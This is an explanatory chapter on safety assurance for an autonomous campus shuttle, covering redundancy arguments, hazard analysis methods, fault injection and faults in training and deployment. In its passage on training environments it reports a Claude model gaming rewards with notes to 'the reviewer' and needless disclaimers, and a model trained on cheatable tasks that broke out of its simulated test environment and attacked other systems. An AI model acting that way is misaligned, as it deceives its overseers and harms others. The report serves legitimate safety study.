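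Records from normal service can miss failures that redundant components share. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detectors object by object and looks for the attributes that explain their disagreements. This can reveal where each detector is weak, but if both miss a person, there is no disagreement to find. So a long period of agreement between the shuttle's channels can't show that they fail separately.

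Most of the justification has to come from analysis. The engineers list everything the two channels have in common, such as the power supply, the clock, a mounting bracket or the person who cleans both sensors. They separate what they can and estimate the risk from the rest. For example, mud from a puddle could cover both the camera and the lidar, so the engineers might mount them at different heights. They can't be certain the list is complete, and a figure as low as 0.5% is still a judgement that an assessor can reasonably question.

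### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the shared fraction if one channel is simple enough. The idea goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed it contained no design faults.

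Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if its design will never cause a critical failure, however many demands it faces. Nobody can be certain of this, so assessors estimate the probability *q* that the channel is imperfect. Let *p* be the failure probability of the complex channel. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect channel fails every time the complex one does. This gives

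P(system fails) ≤ *p* × *q*

We may multiply these two numbers because imperfection is a property of the whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Knowing that the simple channel has a flaw somewhere does not make the detector more likely to fail on today's demand. Two failure probabilities, by contrast, both depend on how difficult the demand is. If the shuttle's detector fails on 10⁻³ of demands and the assessors are 99% confident that the lidar channel is perfect, the bound is

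10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

In practice, the assessors don't know *p* and *q* exactly. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessors are 95% confident that *p* is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻², they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵.

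The bound of 10⁻⁵ uses up the shuttle's whole budget and leaves nothing for the brakes. It also assumes that doubts about one channel are unrelated to doubts about the other. That is wrong if, say, both channels depend on the same mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for everything that could defeat both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

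They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. The total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the shuttle's budget, and no improvement to either channel can bring it below 10⁻⁵. They consider values as low as 10⁻⁷ plausible for the common causes alone, but the university would have to persuade the assessors. It could instead reduce the number of demands. If barriers along the busiest stretch reduced how often someone stepped into the shuttle's path from once every 10 hours to once every 21, the budget would rise to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, just enough for both channels and the brakes.

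The channels must also share as little coordinating machinery as possible. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge, but the one selected could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby consider this essentially a common-cause failure, which came from a flawed rule for judging the computers' health. On the shuttle, the lidar channel must be able to apply the brakes even when the detector appears to be healthy.

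Any known gap in the simple channel is a more immediate problem. The lidar monitor described earlier treats objects as stationary, and at full speed it may not detect a person lying on the path in time. A channel with a known gap is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the bound goes back to 10⁻³. The designers can restrict the claim to the demands that the monitor covers and count the others separately. But if the monitor doesn't cover 1% of demands and the detector misses one in 1,000 of those, these misses alone add 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure. The detector may do even worse on them, because people lying down are probably rare in its training images. It is safer to close the gap, for example by lowering the shuttle's top speed.

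These conditions favour a second channel that is simple enough to prove correct, because a proof covers every demand in its specification, easy or difficult, rather than only the demands that were tested. For thoroughly verified software, Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and the developers then have to replace the channel. A detector that missed two people in 3,000 staged crossings could never qualify, but a short program that compares a measured distance with a braking limit could. The proof would not cover the lidar's measurements, so the developers would also need physical evidence that the sensor detects a person in a dark coat, in heavy rain or through a dirty sensor cover.

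## Searching the design for failures before it is built

A shuttle with a detector, a lidar monitor and working brakes can meet every written requirement and still do something dangerous that the requirements don't cover. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask developers to search the design for hazardous failures at each level of detail. The most suitable search method depends on how much of the design exists.

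### Guidewords for an abstract design

Early on, the designers know what information will flow through the shuttle but not which camera or processor will handle it. At this stage they can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured form of team brainstorming that, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), dates from the 1960s. The team combines each flow with each word on a fixed list of guidewords and asks how the flow could deviate from what the designers intended. Ten flows and seven guidewords give 70 combinations to discuss.

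For perception, the team has to decide what each guideword means. Hawkins and colleagues suggest reading "less" as fewer objects than are present, "part of" as an object detected only in part, and "other than" as a wrong label. They also propose two additional guidewords, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The last one prompts the team to look for information that is wrong but believable, as in this line for the shuttle:

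| Flow | Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a person, from detector to driving software | Erroneous but credible | The detector reports 15 metres when the person is 12 metres away | The camera bracket has sagged by 2 degrees | The shuttle brakes too late | Compare the distance with the lidar's |

The camera sits 2 metres above the ground, and the software calculates a person's distance from how far below the horizon their feet appear. For a person 12 metres away, that angle is 9.5 degrees. If the camera sags by 2 degrees, the software measures 7.5 degrees and calculates a distance of about 15 metres, which would pass any plausibility check.

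### Failure modes of the chosen components

Once the designers have chosen a camera, they can find out how that model fails. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways in which each component can fail and trace the effect of each one up to the whole vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose cameras measure its distance from the footpath. The cameras work badly when strong sunlight falls at a sharp angle to the road, so the shuttle may drive too close to the people walking there. For the campus shuttle, the row might look like this:

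| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the detector | Effect on the shuttle | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Low sun washes out part of the image | It misses people and the edge of the footpath | It fails to brake, or drives too close to the footpath | Count the fully white pixels |

Nothing in the camera is broken, so a team that lists only defects would leave this row out.

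The early and late methods overlap. Meeting records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe a functional version of FMEA, in which the analyst starts with the effects and traces them back to causes, and a component-level version, used once the equipment is known. With both versions, engineers normally consider one failure at a time, so they need another method for combinations of failures.

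### Fault trees for combinations

Engineers build a fault tree downwards from an unwanted event. Under an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, and under an AND gate, all of them must occur. Suppose the camera and the lidar share a power supply:

- The shuttle does not brake for a person (OR)
  - The brakes fail (*B*)
  - Neither channel orders a stop (AND)
    - The detector channel fails (OR): the detector misses the person (*D*), or the supply voltage drops (*S*)
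    - The lidar channel fails (OR): the lidar misses the person (*L*), or the supply voltage drops (*S*)

With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the tree simplifies to

*B* + (*D* + *S*) · (*L* + *S*) = *B* + *S* + *D* · *L*

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is just sufficient to cause the unwanted event. *S* is a cut set on its own, so a voltage drop alone defeats both channels. Simply multiplying the failure probabilities of the two branches would miss this common cause.

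A complete loss of power is harmless because the springs then close the brakes. A partial drop is dangerous if it disables both sensors while the computers keep reporting a clear path. With separate supplies, this failure would require two voltage drops at the same time.

### Unsafe interactions between working parts

Some accidents happen even though every component meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of them to engineers drawing the system boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which addresses such accidents. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, through which commands, and with what feedback.

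Analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe: it is not given when needed, it is given when dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. They then look for the causes of each unsafe command and write a constraint to prevent it.

One such action for the shuttle is "the remote operator releases the brakes while a person is directly in front of the vehicle". Suppose the lidar monitor has correctly stopped the shuttle for a student. She drops her phone and kneels in front of the bumper to pick it up, below the lidar's beams and outside the camera's view. The lidar detects nothing in the path, the self-tests pass, and the operator sees an empty road and releases the brakes. No component has failed, so an FMEA of the camera, the lidar and the radio link could easily miss this case. The constraint might be that the shuttle shall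 not accept a release command until a sensor in the bumper confirms that the space in front is empty.

### Injecting faults into a prototype

All four methods depend on engineers correctly predicting how the design will respond. With a prototype, they can check those predictions by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and observing the result. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real on-board computer to a driving simulation, so it doesn't need a vehicle.

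The testers take their faults from the HAZOP and FMEA tables. They can check the list for gaps by comparing it with the five classes in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They run each scenario with and without the fault, and record whether a check detected it, whether the monitor commanded a stop and whether the fallback stopped the shuttle in time. They must also confirm that the fault took effect, because flipping a bit in unused memory, for example, would not test any of these responses.

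Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report such tests on an embedded computer that received simulated camera images ten times a second. They delayed or dropped images, shifted the cameras' assumed positions and flipped bits in the processors. With separate modules for perception, planning and control, the system completed this share of its missions:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
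|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The system would have looked robust if it had been tested only on following another vehicle. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception, probably because no later component can correct a wrong command from the control software. On the shuttle, this is a reason to give the brake controller the strongest protection. However, the figures are counts of completed missions, so they don't distinguish a collision from a safe stop.

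Testers can also inject errors directly into the information that perception passes to the driving software, without simulating what causes them. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with plausible errors such as missing vehicles, phantom vehicles and late reports. They analysed 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with an injected error. The errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall, by 5.20 for missed vehicles and by 1.81 for delays. Only about 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision, so even with a fivefold increase, most runs would not.

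This method works with any detector, but it can't show how often the detector makes such errors. It suits monitor testing well because a monitor has to respond correctly whatever caused the error. In the monitor tests described earlier, Bansal and colleagues injected the error one step later, by replacing the learned system's driving actions instead of its perception.

Injecting faults at random can make a system look safer than it is. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the stored parameters of a driver-assistance network in simulation. With randomly chosen bit flips, the car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as with no fault. When the researchers searched for the most harmful flips and used STPA to identify the most vulnerable moments, the car left its lane in 76% of runs.

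Neither figure estimates how often the shuttle would fail on the road. The network has more than 53 billion possible two-bit faults, so a few hundred random trials reveal little about the worst ones, and the researchers selected the faults behind the 76% figure for their effect. The finding still matters for the design because common error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits in a word but not repair them. The shuttle therefore needs a rule for that case, such as stopping and reloading the model.

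A search can also vary the settings of sensor faults. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a program that did this for camera and lidar faults and kept refining those that brought the Apollo driving system closer to a safety violation. The program found violations, which the researchers followed up with physical experiments.

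### From a finding to a new design

Hawkins and colleagues allow three main responses to a hazardous failure. Developers can change the design, narrow the operating domain or add a safety requirement. Each could deal with the low sun, and each creates a new problem:

| Response | Example | Possible new hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Use the lidar to find the edge of the footpath too | One lidar fault now affects both steering and emergency braking |
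| Narrow the operating domain | Suspend service when the sun is low and ahead | A delayed shuttle is still on the loop when the limit takes effect |
| Add a requirement | Slow to 6 km/h when more than 5% of the pixels are white | The shuttle brakes whenever it leaves the shade of a tree, and a cyclist behind runs into it |

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the analysis after every design change. Judging by the table, developers should also repeat it after the other two responses. If the existing design already deals with a failure, for example through a redundant sensor, the developers record why and leave the design unchanged.

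Fault injection can also reveal that an earlier fix causes trouble. The shuttle's drive commands expire after 0.2 seconds, so that a crashed computer can't keep it moving. Suppose the software sends one command per image, ten times a second, and 1% of the images get lost independently. Two losses in a row let a command expire, which happens about

36,000 × 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 3.6 times an hour

Each time, the shuttle brakes for no reason and standing passengers may fall. If commands lasted 0.4 seconds, this would happen only when four images in a row went missing, about once in 2,800 hours.

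But the longer lifetime delays braking after a real crash. In the worst case, the computer crashes just as it is about to order a stop, 0.6 seconds after a person comes into view. The last drive command remains valid for another 0.4 seconds, and the brake controller needs a further 0.2 seconds. Braking then starts 1.2 seconds after the person appears, the latest that the safe operating concept allows. Preventing the loss of images is the better solution, and the designers would then have to analyse the new cable or the second camera link.

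The team can stop when every hazardous failure found in a full round of analysis has a justified response. The analysis may still have missed some hazardous failures.

### How complete the analysis is

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) points out that nobody can verify before deployment that a team has found every way a system could cause harm. Experts' analyses also differ in form, and five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. The available evidence therefore mostly compares methods with each other.

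*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA but took 22 minutes longer. They scored 21% higher than those who used fault trees but took 28 minutes longer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone who already works in system safety would need only a few weeks to learn STPA.

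Evidence from real designs also favours STPA. NRC's *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018) describes a blind test in which analysts using STPA found a real problem that had involved no component failure. In another trial, NRC staff used STPA to examine control systems and found real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis that found previously unrecognised hazards in two machine-learning systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in criminal justice.

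These successes show that STPA can find what other methods miss, but they do not show how much it overlooks. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* reports that many regard STPA's results as a superset of the older methods' results. However, a comparison of six approaches, presented to the NRC, concluded that no single method was sufficient, so it does not support relying on STPA alone.

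Two teams that work separately can make a rough estimate of what is still missing. If one finds 40 hazardous failures, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two teams have found 46 failures between them, so about four remain. The formula behind this estimate assumes that a failure found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both teams find the obvious failures and overlook the obscure ones, so more than four probably remain.

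### Language models as analysts

Language models can produce candidate hazards quickly, and some are useful. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT named failure modes that human analysts had missed. Siddique summarises trials with mixed results. In one, 64% of a model's responses on hazards contained useful information. In another, only 19 to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

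*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. It used cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed for car manufacturers' projects, all concerning unintended drive force in different traffic situations. The models were very good at naming the people at risk but did badly at connecting the malfunction to the particular situation, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

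The models also did badly at assigning automotive safety integrity levels. On a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, the best model scored 0.261. Many of the errors were dangerous because they set the level too low. The models wrongly decided that 14.9% of the cases at levels A to C needed no integrity level, and this share rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first. Later models may do better, but a developer would need to test them on cases with known answers before relying on their ratings.

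Software around the model can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that creates four empty slots for each command, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the slots cover only the commands in the control diagram, which the model also draws. If the model leaves out the remote operator, the tool creates no slots for that operator's command to release the brakes.

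Models can also prepare fault-injection tests. Yuan and Kurdahi trained a model to turn a driving scenario and a fault description into an executable test. For the modular system, 96% of its tests compiled, compared with 68% before training. They estimate that using the model reduces preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. The total time for a campaign of 1,000 runs would fall only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs take as long as before.

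Siddique worries mainly about how a model's list affects the engineers. Those who start from one tend to check its entries instead of looking for what it lacks, and may drop a hazard they thought of themselves because the model didn't mention it. Siddique estimates that checking takes up 60 to 70% of the effort, but bases this on general research on automation, not on measurements of safety analysts. The proposed remedy takes little extra work. The shuttle's engineers would complete their own HAZOP before asking a model to find gaps in it, or have the model work separately and merge the two lists afterwards.

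## Preventing faults while the system is built

Hazard analysis examines the shuttle as designed, but the developers may accidentally build one that differs from the design. For example, someone may overlook crouching people when labelling images, or the software that compresses the detector may round its numbers too coarsely. Such faults arise during construction, which covers everything between design and operation: data preparation, training, coding, conversion, integration and testing.

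### Prevention, removal and tolerance

Developers can avoid introducing faults, find and remove them before the shuttle enters service, or keep the shuttle safe despite them. Avižienis and colleagues call these approaches fault prevention, fault removal and fault tolerance. The lidar monitor and its brake circuit provide fault tolerance, but the safety case still relies on a detector that fails on no more than one demand in 1,000.

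Prevention is usually the cheapest approach to systematic faults. Suppose the plan for collecting images includes a list of postures. Adding "crouching against a low sun" costs an afternoon with a few volunteers. If nobody thinks of it, the testers have to come across the fault by chance. It appears in one demand in 1,500, so the probability that none of 3,000 random demands triggers it is

(1 − 1/1,500)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

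or about one in seven. If the testers do find the fault, the developers still have to take the same photographs. They must also train the detector again and repeat the tests, because the new model may behave differently elsewhere. If the testers miss it, every shuttle has the fault.

Prevention is less effective against random failures such as a corroded cable, for which a spare or a regular check can be more worthwhile. It also works only against faults that someone anticipates, so developers still need the other two approaches.

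### Analysing training as a production process

Manufacturers have long examined their assembly lines for ways to produce a bad part. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, describes how to apply the same method, process failure modes and effects analysis, to the training of a model. This version of FMEA covers the ways a step in making the detector can go wrong and leave a fault in it. Engineers write down the steps in order and list the possible mistakes at each one, with their effects and the checks that would catch them. For the shuttle, part of the result might look like this:

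| Stage | Typical fault | How it shows | What prevents or exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | No images of crouching people | Good test scores, then misses in service | List of required conditions, with a count of images for each |
| Labelling | No boxes around people half hidden by vans | The detector ignores such people | Written rule for hard cases; two labellers per image |
| Training code | Mirrored images with unmirrored boxes | Slightly lower accuracy, no error message | Inspection of a few processed images |
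| Training run | A processor returns a wrong result without warning | A sudden jump in the training error, or nothing | Reproducible runs; repeated calculations |
| Conversion | Rounding pushes weak scores below the threshold | A few new misses | Comparison of outputs before and after |
| Integration | The camera sends blue first, but the model expects red first | Lower scores for some clothing | Small, precisely specified interface; adding one component at a time |
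| Release | A shuttle loads the new model with the old threshold | One vehicle behaves differently | One package for model and settings; gradual release |

Many manufacturers rank each possible mistake from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ranks. Missing boxes around half-hidden people might score 9 × 5 × 8 = 360. A wrong colour order might score 7 × 3 × 2 = 42, with a detection rank of only 2 because a single test image can reveal it. The product is only a rough guide, since a rare mistake that could kill someone (10 × 2 × 5) gets the same score of 100 as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5). The team should therefore deal with every severe mistake regardless of its score.

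This analysis identifies what could go wrong in training, but the safety case also needs evidence that the developers did the work properly. AMLAS, the University of York's guide to assuring machine learning, organises this evidence into six stages: the scope of the assurance, the safety requirements on the learned component, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers record their decisions and complete part of the safety argument. For example, because the component must report people at least 12 metres ahead, the images must include people at that distance, in every posture and kind of light in the operating domain.

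AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and for three separate data sets. Developers train with one and test their own work with another. The third is for verification, and the developers should not have access to it. If they could see which people the detector missed, they could adjust the detector until it found them, and the final score would no longer predict how well it detects other people.

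### Collecting and labelling data

Some faults in the data make test results look better than they should. Suppose each student who crosses the path appears in 20 successive images, and the developers randomly assign 80% of all images to training and the rest to testing. The probability that all 20 images of one student go into the training set is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the probability for the test set is negligible. Almost 99% of the students therefore appear in both sets, and the detector can score well by matching coats from the training images. The developers can largely avoid this by assigning each day's recordings entirely to one set.

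Having two people label each image separately exposes careless mistakes, because they rarely miss the same person in an image by accident. But labellers, like separate programming teams, share any gap in their instructions, such as a missing rule for people whose legs are visible under a van door. Developers can find some of these gaps by checking where labellers disagree, and should then write rules to fill them.

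Each version of the data set should remain unchanged, and the developers should store its hash with every model they train on it. If someone discovers a labelling mistake a year later, they can find out which shuttles run a model trained on the faulty labels. A version may have to change if a student asks for their images to be deleted. The developers can then no longer reproduce the old model exactly, but they should at least record what they removed and when.

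### Training code and training tasks

Faults in training code seldom cause a crash. Suppose a program mirrors some images from left to right to add variety but doesn't move the boxes that mark pedestrians. A pedestrian on the left then has a box on the right. Training still makes progress because the other images are correct, so the developers notice only a disappointing score, which they may blame on difficult data. Drawing the boxes onto a few mirrored images would reveal the fault. Another quick test is to train the model on only ten images, which it should be able to memorise. If it can't, there is a more basic fault, such as a layer whose parameters never change.

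Language models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores their attempts at tasks. Developers call each task with its scoring program an environment. A faulty environment may contain a task that nobody can solve, or a scoring program that a model can trick into giving full marks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rare account of how common such faults are at a leading developer. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the software. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable scoring, broken tasks and wrong settings.

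Anthropic had already discarded three days of training of its model Claude Mythos Preview in February because of such a fault. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic had stored earlier states of the model, so it could return to one from before this behaviour appeared. Wrong settings caused a second kind of fault. A fraction of runs trained the model on its own written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could lead the model to hide its reasoning. All environments now have to follow a common specification that reduces the risk of this mistake.

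Automatic checks did not solve the problem by themselves, as Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training for longer. To test the effects of such faults, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, it doesn't show how much harm a small share of them causes in normal training.

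### Silent data corruption in the training run

Hardware can introduce faults even when the data and code are correct. In silent data corruption, a processor produces a wrong result without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits, and aggressive voltage and frequency settings among the causes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that some corruption bypasses error-correcting codes. For example, a code that protects stored numbers can't detect that the processor made an addition error before storing the result.

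Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the processors calculate a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change with each parameter, and the software uses it to update the parameters. Suppose one gradient value is 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. If the lowest bit flips, the value changes by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and training visibly collapses.

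Errors between these extremes are harder to notice. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that wrong intermediate values were generally infrequent, but some were off by large factors. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the largest immediate error is not necessarily the most harmful. Some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. Developers may see a sudden jump in the training error much later, or see nothing and end up with a worse model.

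The risk of silent corruption grows with the size of the run. Suppose corruption begins once in a million processor-hours, an invented figure. Training the shuttle's detector on 8 processors for three days takes 576 processor-hours, so the chance of corruption is about 0.06%. A run on 10,000 processors for 60 days takes 14.4 million processor-hours, so its developers should expect about 14 corruptions.

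Developers can defend themselves by watching overall signals such as the training error, checking selected calculations, searching for faulty processors, or doing the work twice. Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. If *C* = *AB*, then adding up each row of *C* must give the same result as multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*. Take

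*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The row sums of *B* are 11 and 15, and *A* times these gives 41 and 93, which are also the row sums of *C*. If a fault turned the 22 into 26, the first row of *C* would add up to 45, and the software would repeat the multiplication. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a billion individual products and the check only another million. Because of ordinary rounding, the check has to allow a small tolerance, so it misses very small errors.

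*TrainSDC* reports that its own protection kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were sparse. Protected training also succeeded when faults were dense enough to make unprotected training fail. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often real processors produce such faults. Developers need to know that to decide how much protection is worth adding.

The shuttle's developers can train the detector twice on different machines and compare the results. For the run to be reproducible, they must fix the software versions, the order of the images and the starting values of the random-number generators. They must also fix the order of additions, because it can change the result when numbers are rounded. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If the developers control all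 this, the two models should be identical, and any difference is a reason to investigate.

### Conversion for the on-board computer

The shuttle's computer is less powerful than the machines used for training, so the developers compress the detector. A common method replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which can represent only 256 values. If the values in a layer run from 0 to 25.5, they are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and 3.14 becomes 3.1. A single outlier of 255 would increase the step from 0.1 to 1 for the whole layer, and 3.14 would become 3.

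Average accuracy is a poor test of the conversion. Suppose the verification recordings show 20,000 people, of whom the original detector misses 16 and the compressed one 17. If both detectors miss only nine of the same people, the compressed one misses eight whom the original found. If six of those eight are crouching, the conversion has created a new systematic fault. The developers should therefore compare the two versions person by person and look at what the new misses have in common. They can also compare scores, because a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 is a warning sign even if the threshold is 0.5 and the detector still reports the person.

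They have to run this comparison on the actual on-board computer, with the compiler and settings they will use in service. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, can contain faults or change how the program rounds numbers.

### Integration and release

Components that work separately can still fail together because their developers made different assumptions. For example, a camera that sends colours in the wrong order is easier to diagnose if the camera and the detector are the only new parts. Developers should therefore connect one component at a time and run the same recorded images through the connected components after each addition. If the result changes unexpectedly, they should check the latest addition first.

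Small interfaces also help prevent faults. If the driving software receives only a list of positions, speeds and times, with their units, a few dozen tests can cover the types of message it accepts. If it can also read the detector's internal variables, someone who reorganises the detector may change the shuttle's behaviour without noticing. The model, its threshold and the image-preparation software belong in one package with one version number, so that no shuttle can combine parts that nobody has tested together.

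A gradual release limits the harm from faults that remain. The university might update one shuttle before the other 19 and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back quickly. Suppose the new version doubles the rate of needless stops from one every 50 hours to one every 25. After 50 hours, the operator would expect two stops instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After 500 hours, it would expect 20 instead of 10, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A short trial on one vehicle can therefore reveal a gross fault, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

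### Three bugs that degraded Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that got past the company's checks in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude language models on several kinds of hardware, and faults in this infrastructure, not in the models' parameters, made some answers worse.

The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users received poor answers repeatedly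 while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to the probabilities it has calculated. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

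The third fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on these chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. The software dropped the token because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers while the compiler had switched others to 32-bit. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401. In the 16-bit format, both round to about 0.4004 and tie, but in 32 bits the second is larger, so different parts of the program can select different tokens as the most probable.

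In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so a test there would not have revealed the fault.

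Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and spot checks and released them to small groups first. The company gives several reasons why this wasn't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

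The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A calculation with invented scores illustrates the problem. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and Claude normally gets 80% right. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and only 40% of those answers are right, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. The score's standard error is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by 6.4 points, but only if the test requests took the same route as real users' requests.

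Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and has committed to running quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient, and added a test for unexpected characters. The shuttle's developers have an easier task, because the stored images they use to detect damaged hardware can also reveal such faults. They should record the reason for every workaround and treat its removal as a design change that requires a full set of tests.

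### Proofs written by AI

AI can now also do much of the building, including work that used to be too expensive. Developers commonly look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A formal proof goes further because it covers every possible input within its stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A proof checker, a program that accepts only valid steps, can verify them, so people don't have to read them all.

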